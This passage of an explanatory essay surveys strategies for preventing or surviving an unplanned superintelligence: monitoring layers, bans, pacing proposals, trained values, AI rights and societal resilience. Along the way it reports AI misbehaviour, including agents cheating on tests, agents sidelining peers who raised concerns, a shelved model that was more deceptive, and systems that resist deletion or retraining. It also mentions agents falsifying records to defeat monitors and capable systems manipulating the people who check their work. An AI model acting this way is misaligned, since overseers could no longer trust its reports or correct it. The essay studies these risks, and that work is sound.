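The third layer is monitoring. Trained people would oversee the market with the power to intervene, and other teams would keep attacking it to find its weaknesses. The fourth layer is outside regulation, including rules for who pays when a group of agents causes harm, insurance that costs more for riskier agents, and taxes on any group that gathers a dangerous amount of computing power.

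The layers protect much better if they fail for different reasons. If each misses one dangerous event in ten, and the failures are independent, the four together miss only one in 10,000. But suppose in one case in 100 the agents find a trick that defeats every layer, such as falsifying the records that all of them rely on. Then at least one event in 100 gets through, however good the layers are otherwise.

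#### What would insulation cost?

Tomašev and colleagues also want to separate the market from the open internet, banks and essential services. Agents would get outside information only through approved channels, and a person would check their messages, payments and code before any of these could affect anything outside the market.

Complete separation would be safest, but it would remove most of the reason to have agents. A travel agent can't book a train ticket, for example, if it can't reach the railway company. Partial separation is expensive too. If a company's agents send 20,000 messages a day and a person takes 30 seconds to check each one, the checking takes about 167 hours, a full day's work for 21 people. Many companies bought agents to avoid that kind of labor cost. Tomašev and colleagues call the conflict between safety and usefulness the "leakage problem", because every channel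 that lets an agent do something useful could also let a dangerous ability out. They add that a very capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the people who check its work.

Safer agents may also lose business to faster and cheaper ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that customers would pay extra for. This could work for a bank, which loses money if its agent makes a bad payment. It would work less well against the risk of a patchwork AGI, which would mostly harm people who had never bought an agent. Governments would probably have to require such safeguards, in enough countries that agents couldn't trade elsewhere to avoid them.

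### Does competition make bans futile?

Vinge thought competition would defeat any ban. He argued that all advances in automation bring such large economic and military advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He expected this to be true even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it.

That last claim is doubtful. Suppose a government values the present at 0, being first to a superintelligence that it can control at 100, and a disaster at −1,000. If the chance of disaster is *p*, being first is worth

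100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* = 100 − 1,100*p*,

which is negative if *p* is more than about 9%. A frightened government would then prefer that nobody built a superintelligence, even if it was sure to win the race. It would still have a reason to race if it expected its rivals to build one anyway, since staying out would not protect it. Frightened governments therefore need a way to check on one another more than they need to be persuaded.

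Vinge is more convincing about the smaller advances that lead to superintelligence. An AI that is slightly better at designing drugs or weapons is valuable and probably won't destroy anyone, and nobody can tell which advance is the last safe one. Governments could therefore keep competing until one of them built a superintelligence, even if they all agreed it would be a disaster.

#### Nuclear weapons

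In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, although they were bitter rivals and the tests were useful. Each could detect the others' tests from far away. They gave up relatively little, because they could keep their weapons and continue testing underground. France and China did not join, and went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

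The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, which has 191 parties, is a closer comparison because it tries to stop countries from getting nuclear weapons at all. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built them, and North Korea withdrew and built them too. Yet many countries that could have built them have not, so Vinge's rule fails more often than it holds.

A ban on superintelligence would have to work better than the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has. The world has survived four more countries getting nuclear weapons, but it might not survive a single uncontrolled superintelligence. The treaty also let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them, while a superintelligence ban would have to bind the strongest countries too. And AI research is much easier to hide than a nuclear explosion.

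#### Human cloning

Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Dozens of countries have since banned the cloning of people, and there is no confirmed case of a cloned child, although in 2018 Chinese scientists announced the first monkeys cloned by the same method. This apparent restraint may not carry over to AI, because cloning offers a country almost no advantage. A clone of a great physicist would start life as a baby and might not become a physicist. Most people also find human cloning repugnant, whereas more than a billion people already use AI.

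Such a rule can be easy to break. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos. Most scientists condemned this, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. The rule survived, and only a few children were put at risk. With a superintelligence, punishing the first person to break the rule might come too late to prevent the harm.

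Human cloning and nuclear tests are deliberate acts, so these cases show only that countries can refrain from something they would know they were doing. Limits on chips and large training runs also apply to deliberate acts, so the cases support those limits much more than they support a ban on a mind that could emerge unplanned.

### Have developers slowed down by themselves?

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

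A company in a very competitive market can therefore hold back a product because of how it behaves. The delay was short, though, and a company that decides not to sell a model can still continue its research and run the model internally, where an unplanned jump in ability is most likely to happen first.

Many people inside the industry say that companies can't slow down much on their own. In July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, Pacing the Frontier (2026). They warned that automated research could make AI improve faster than people could understand or control, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Stan (2026) reported on the letter that month in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. It has since reached 1,171 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists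 of OpenAI and Meta AI.

The letter asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools a slowdown would need, but it did not call for an immediate slowdown. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) says that nobody yet knows what pacing would mean in practice, which makes it easy to support and hard to carry out.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies publish how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures. Companies would then have to cut the share they use to make AI more capable. In one example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, which they say is probably not long enough to prevent an AI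 takeover.

Their plan would slow self-improvement at the leading laboratories, but it might make a patchwork AGI more likely. In the example, customers would get 2.7 times as much computing power, and many would use it to run more agents. The plan would therefore also need safeguards against a patchwork AGI.

Lobbying is another test of companies' intentions, though a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still prefer rules that place little burden on it. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous models harder to block than they already were.

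### The case against a pause

A pause would delay AI's benefits along with its dangers. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually let doctors prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 6 million more deaths. With more than 8 billion people alive, a year's pause would still save more lives than that, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points. But nobody knows whether a pause would lower the chance by that much, or at all.

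Leicht objects that a pause could raise the danger if development resumed in worse conditions. For example, if chip factories kept running during the pause, companies could train far larger models as soon as it ended, and abilities would jump. Scher and colleagues would allow chip production to continue under supervision, so their plan depends on the pause not ending suddenly.

Rivals may also keep going. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably take a couple of years to catch up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal American methods. China might therefore take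 longer than six months to catch up, but it also has capable researchers of its own.

Amodei signed the July letter but opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). He argues that AI has great benefits, that people can build it safely, and that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead, and so would require an agreement with China. That looks distant, since China has called the American companies' talk of pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

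Critics also fear that governments would abuse the powers a pause requires. Officials would know where every large group of chips was, and could question researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse, because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers might put between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. Their comparison assumes that such a machine is coming soon. If it is decades away, the surveillance would begin now to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen.

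Enforcement could be either too weak or too violent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the strength of a rule requiring tests before release depends on whether the agency running them has enough staff and equipment to keep up with every new model. The treaty proposed on Yudkowsky and Soares's website would let countries sabotage or bomb another country's data centres as a last resort, even if that country never signed. It would require credible evidence and a proportionate response, but a government that acted on a mistake could start a war.

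An accident would make such a mistake more likely, because a country whose company had unknowingly crossed a limit would look to other countries much like one that was cheating. The channel for reporting accidental discoveries could prevent that mistake, but only if people trusted that a report would bring help rather than punishment.

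## How could people live through the change if it is not prevented?

If an unplanned superintelligence appeared tomorrow, people would have to face it with the AI models, laws, power stations and food stores they already have. Most preparations for surviving it therefore have to start before anyone knows they will be needed. Some are meant to make the new mind friendlier or give it reasons to cooperate, while others are meant to make people more capable or harder to harm.

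### Values inherited from existing models

An unexpected mind would probably develop from something that already exists. If it grew out of a current language model, it might keep some of the values that developers had trained into that model, such as honesty and a reluctance to hurt people. Developers could therefore improve everyone's chances of survival by training good values into ordinary models now, even without knowing which of them might give rise to such a mind.

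For this to work, the model has to keep its values through whatever makes it more capable. Developers usually add values late in training, and further training can weaken them, so some researchers have tried adding them earlier. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes models that were trained on text presenting AI in a positive way while they were first learning to predict words. These models and a comparison group then went through the same later training, including about 150,000 safety examples. The models trained on the positive text still behaved better than the comparison group.

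*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tests what happens when someone trains a model further for an unrelated purpose, as a company might do with its mail software. The researchers trained several models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material. All of them then did worse on tests of their values, although those that had learned values from the start of training still scored higher than the others. Early training did not clearly protect against direct requests for harmful help, which succeeded about 2% of the time before the chemistry training and 20 to 60% of the time after it. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%. That is only one safety example for every 20 others, so developers could easily supply such a set with every model they release for download.

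Good values may also protect a model against bad training. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports an experiment that trained models to give harmful health advice. A model with earlier training in beneficial traits lost 0.08 points on a general test of misalignment, while one without it lost 0.36. But the second model had no reinforcement learning, so the protection may not come from the beneficial traits in particular.

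Other results are less encouraging. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), training a model to be more helpful greatly weakened the compassion for animals that researchers had instilled in it, but training it to write code did not. This is a problem because customers want helpful models. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour after narrow training, hardly changed models' scores on a test of general knowledge. A company that checked only whether its model still worked would therefore miss the change. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that it is still unclear whether values instilled in a model survive further reinforcement learning.

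None of these experiments involved a large jump in ability. A model may give kind answers because it has learned what kind answers look like, so its answers are weak evidence of what it would do once it could carry out plans nobody could check. Trained values take little effort to add and probably help, but relying on them alone would be risky.

#### Do well-behaved agents make a well-behaved group?

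A network of models might not keep its values even if every model in it did. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compares single agents with groups in which a manager agent divides up the work. Asked to build a news recommendation system, single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards in 30 of 50 runs, while groups relied on a language model with no explicit safeguards in 37 of 50. Agents that noticed an ethical problem often failed to get the others to act, and some agents left those that had complained off later emails. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) identifies a related mechanism, in which agents go along with the group.

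*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) agrees that aligned agents can form a misaligned group, but points out that none of the studies it reviews shows that the agents were perfectly aligned at the start. Agents in a group can also misbehave for a simpler reason, such as a badly worded instruction. In Vaid's experiments on cheating, 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work, compared with 7% of agents working alone. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. People can reword an instruction much more easily than they can change how groups behave.

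Organisation can also make a group more reliable than its members. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes a system in which the agents that check work see different information from the agents that produce it, much as a company separates the people who approve payments from those who make them. Given an impossible research task, the system at first tried to invent material, but over five rounds it moved towards refusing and suggesting alternatives. This is only one example, and someone had to design the system, whereas a patchwork AGI that formed by itself would have no one to separate its duties.

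### Making people more intelligent

Vinge hoped that people might become superintelligent themselves instead of being left behind. He called this intelligence amplification and thought it would probably be easier than building an artificial mind, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in producing the human brain. His projects included computers that people could use anywhere, software that helps groups think together, and decision programs that take guidance from their users as well as giving it. He also wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers, to see whether a team could beat a person or a computer playing alone.

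For a while, people could improve on a chess program's play by working with it. In 2005, two amateur players with three ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner probably adds little or nothing. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on a range of tasks and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. A superintelligence would be far better than its human partners, and they would often overrule it when it was right.

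The inventor Ray Kurzweil proposes a closer merger. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that microscopic robots will connect people's brains to computers in the 2030s, and that by 2045 this will multiply human intelligence a millionfold. If he is right, people will have no separate race of machines to fear. But no such robots exist. And if a machine did a million times as much thinking as the brain attached to it, the brain would contribute little, so the person's interests would be safe only if the machine part shared them.

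Today's brain implants mostly restore abilities that people have lost. They help patients greatly, but a healthy person can already do more with a phone. Neuralink said in January 2026 that 21 people had joined its trials. Its first patient, who is paralysed, controls a computer cursor by thought. In a 2023 study at Stanford, an implant turned a woman's attempts to speak into text at 62 words a minute, with about one word in four wrong. A later implant, in a man who had lost his speech to disease, was more than 97% accurate but slower.

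A faster connection between brain and computer may not help much either, because the brain may limit how fast people can choose and act. Vinge thought that 100 bits per second would be very useful to stroke patients, and that a link into the optic nerve might carry a million. Neuralink's first patient has reached about 8 bits per second with a cursor. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Zheng and Meister estimate that people make choices and act at only about 10 bits per second, whether they are typing, talking or playing a video game.

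Vinge came to doubt that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than AI. He worried that it would create "a rather sinister elite", because people have evolved to treat competition as deadly. He thought a mind built from scratch might be kinder. He also asked what a mind that had grown enormously would still feel for the person it once was. In the end, he was sure only that the idea deserved consideration and might give people more options.

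### Giving AI systems a reason to cooperate

If people can't control a new mind, they might still be able to make a deal with it. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that existing law makes conflict more likely. A company that owns an AI system may delete or retrain it if the system has the wrong goals. A capable system with such goals therefore has a reason to resist, and people who expect resistance have a reason to act first. They illustrate this argument with invented payoffs.

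| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| The AI leaves people alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A law against deleting AI systems would not reliably solve the problem. In this model, an AI would obey people only if it got more than 1,000 for doing so, and people would prefer its obedience to leaving it alone only if they kept more than 3,000. A one-sided attack worth 5,000 leaves enough to meet both conditions, but one worth 3,999 does not. An AI would also have good reason to doubt that people would keep a promise that required them to give up so much.

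Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies already can. An AI might then develop a vaccine in return for computing time. They assume that each trade is worth 3 units to each side, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have won by attacking. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so courts could fine it. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems the right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private.

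Their best evidence comes from trade between people. About twice as many studies have linked trade to peace as have found the opposite, and Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict. But in none of these cases was one side vastly more capable than the other.

The calculation also depends on both sides expecting a very long future together. More trades can't always make up for valuing later gains less, though Salib and Goldstein say they generally would. If each trade has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the last, the expected total from trading is only 3,000, which is less than the gain from attacking a peaceful partner. Trading is worth more only if that chance is below about 1 in 1,667. An AI that expects people to replace it next year, or expects to outgrow them, may not value future trades that highly.

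#### Would a much stronger mind need to trade?

Salib and Goldstein expect trade to continue even if AI becomes better than people at everything, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose a machine can repair a server in a minute and a person takes an hour. If the machine could earn $100 in that minute by doing something else, it gains by paying the person $50 for the repair.

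Yudkowsky objects to this in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*. He argues that comparative advantage assumes both sides go on existing, and that it didn't save horses when cars arrived. In the server example, if the land and energy that support the person for that hour were worth $200 to the machine, it would do better to take them and repair the server itself. It also wouldn't hire the person if it could build a robot to do the job for $10. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, but Yudkowsky doesn't expect a superintelligence to spare even that much. He compares the request to asking a man with $170 billion for $77, which he can easily afford but has no reason to give.

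Salib and Goldstein accept part of this. They say that trade lasts only if the machine is short of something that people don't also need, and that rights would make no difference to a sufficiently powerful AI: "We are dead either way." For less powerful systems, they argue that the destruction a war would cause is a second reason to keep the peace, alongside the gains from trade. If a war would destroy 20% of everything and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect only 40% by fighting, so both would prefer a fair split. But if the machine had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%, it could expect 98% by fighting, and people could have trouble keeping the peace even if they offered it almost everything.

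I. J. Good offered a reason for a stronger mind to be kind even when it gains nothing from trade. Vinge remembered it as the "Meta-Golden Rule": "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." A superintelligence can't be certain that nothing more powerful than itself exists, or ever will, so it might want powerful minds in general to be kind to weaker ones. But its kindness to people would not make a stronger mind kind to it, unless the two reasoned alike or the stronger one was watching. Vinge called the idea wonderful but said that most of his friends didn't believe it, because the payoff is so hard to state. People often break the rule themselves, as when they keep billions of chickens and pigs in conditions that they would hate to share.

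#### Deals with weaker systems

Bargaining looks more promising with a dangerous AI that could not take over. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying such systems to reveal that their goals differ from their makers', so that people can prepare for stronger ones. *Linkpost making deals with early schemers*, a summary by one of its writers, says that an AI capable of taking over probably wouldn't accept.

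Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment with an older model, Claude 3 Opus. Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish let it object to tasks it disliked instead of lying about them, and in some versions offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. It took the offer more than 75% of the time, and they made the donation. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering to pass its objections to the person responsible for model welfare at Anthropic. This suggests that having their objections heard may be enough for some models, or that nobody knows what they want.

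Trust is another obstacle. Researchers often test models in invented situations, so a model has reason to suspect that any offer is another test. Some researchers want companies to mark real offers in a way they never use for false ones. A badly designed reward could also backfire, since an AI rewarded for evidence of its past plotting might plot just to earn the reward. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals that both sides can complete and check soon, so that neither has to rely on a distant promise.

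If a mind emerged by accident, people might not know it was there to bargain with. Partly for this reason, Salib and Goldstein want to grant rights early, so that a system would already know it could get what it wanted peacefully. But property rights would also let a system hidden in mail software rent chips legally, and its lack of chips and money is among the main obstacles to its improving itself. A duty not to improve itself would help only if someone was checking that it complied.

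### Making society harder to break

Even a hostile system needs a way to do harm, such as a flaw in a hospital's computers or a disease that spreads through the air. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) for speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack, which he calls defensive acceleration or d/acc. His examples include secure software, cleaner indoor air and early detection of disease. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who expect AI's effects to come more slowly, also favour making society more resilient. The strategy assumes that the attacker is limited enough for ordinary obstacles to hinder it, which is most likely early in an accident.

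AI can help defenders find software flaws before attackers do, as Anthropic intended when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. But attackers need only one way in, and if a hospital has 500 computers, each with a 1% chance of an unrepaired flaw, the chance that at least one can be attacked is more than 99%. The hospital therefore also needs backups kept offline and separate networks, so that someone who breaks into a reception computer can't reach those in intensive care.

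Manual controls are valuable for the same reason. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Workers restored it within hours by driving to the substations and operating the switches by hand. A more automated network might have had no manual switches, or no staff who remembered how to use them. Hospitals can keep paper forms and water companies can keep hand-operated valves, but these are useful only if staff practise with them. Maintaining these backups costs money every year, though they also help during storms and ordinary computer failures.

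Disease is more dangerous because people can't switch it off. Suppose each sick person infects three others. If air filters prevent half of those infections and good masks prevent half of the rest, each person infects only 0.75 others on average, and the outbreak dies out. Filters and masks work against many airborne diseases, including unidentified ones, while a new vaccine takes time. The first COVID-19 vaccinations outside trials came about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. But an attacker could release several diseases at once or choose one that doesn't spread through the air.

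Institutions may be the slowest part of society to adapt. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. They expect this to force a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions about new weapons, AI-supported dictatorships, resources in space and the treatment of digital minds. In a summary of the paper, they say that a century of progress in a decade is likely even without a feedback loop in which AI improves its own software. At ten times the normal pace, 15 years' worth of change would happen before a law that took 18 months came into force. Governments could agree in advance on who may act in an emergency, for how long, and who can stop them. However, they might prepare for the wrong emergency, or a leader might keep the powers afterwards.

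These measures could prevent a smaller disaster or slow a larger one enough for people to respond. They would not stop a superintelligence that was determined to kill everyone and had time to plan.

### Refuges and personal preparation

A refuge protects people by separating them from a danger until it has passed. During the influenza pandemic of 1918, American Samoa turned away ships and had no deaths from the disease. Nearby Western Samoa let an infected ship land and lost about a fifth of its people. In a 2019 study of islands as refuges from extreme pandemics, Boyd and Wilson ranked Australia, New Zealand and Iceland highest, partly because they can produce their own food and energy.

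A refuge could therefore help with an engineered disease, as long as people close it before the disease arrives. It could also help some people survive a nuclear war started by a false alarm, or a long collapse of electricity and trade. It would need seeds, tools, medicines and people with practical skills, since the survivors might have to rebuild much on their own.

A refuge would not protect anyone from a superintelligence that set out to use all of the planet's land and energy, because that danger would not pass. Such a system could probably find a bunker from building records, deliveries or heat, and even a secret one would only delay it. A refuge also would not help if people survived but permanently lost control. Someone on a remote farm would have no more say over the future than someone in a city, and perhaps less.

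Households can prepare for a failure of banks, power or communications that lasts days or weeks. Sweden's government advises people to be able to manage for a week without outside help. Useful supplies include food that needs no cooking, necessary medicines, a battery radio, some cash and paper copies of important documents and telephone numbers. A family of four needs 112 litres of water for a week, at four litres per person per day. Because AI can imitate voices, families can also agree on a password to ask for if a caller who sounds familiar urgently requests money.

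These precautions are worth taking because most of them also help in a flood or a power cut. They free emergency services to help others, but they are of little help in a disaster that lasts for years.

### How much time would each strategy need?

Forecasters disagree about how quickly a superintelligence would change the world. People would have time to learn and adapt during a slow change, but in a fast one they could rely only on preparations they had already made.

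| Strategy | A change lasting days | A change lasting months | A change lasting years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values inherited from existing models | Help only if earlier training instilled them and they last | Developers could retrain systems that still accept correction | Researchers could test whether values survive gains in ability |
| More intelligent people | No help beyond tools already in use | Better AI tools might help experts, but implants would come too late | Might help somewhat, if AI does not stay far ahead |
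| Bargaining and AI rights | Very weak, unless trust and laws already exist | Short deals that both sides can check | Most promising, while each side still needs the other |
| A more resilient society | Only existing defences and manual controls | Time to repair software and distribute masks | Time to rebuild essential services and reform institutions |
| Refuges and personal preparation | Supplies could cover a short breakdown | A refuge could outlast some pandemics | Little help if people have lost control for good |
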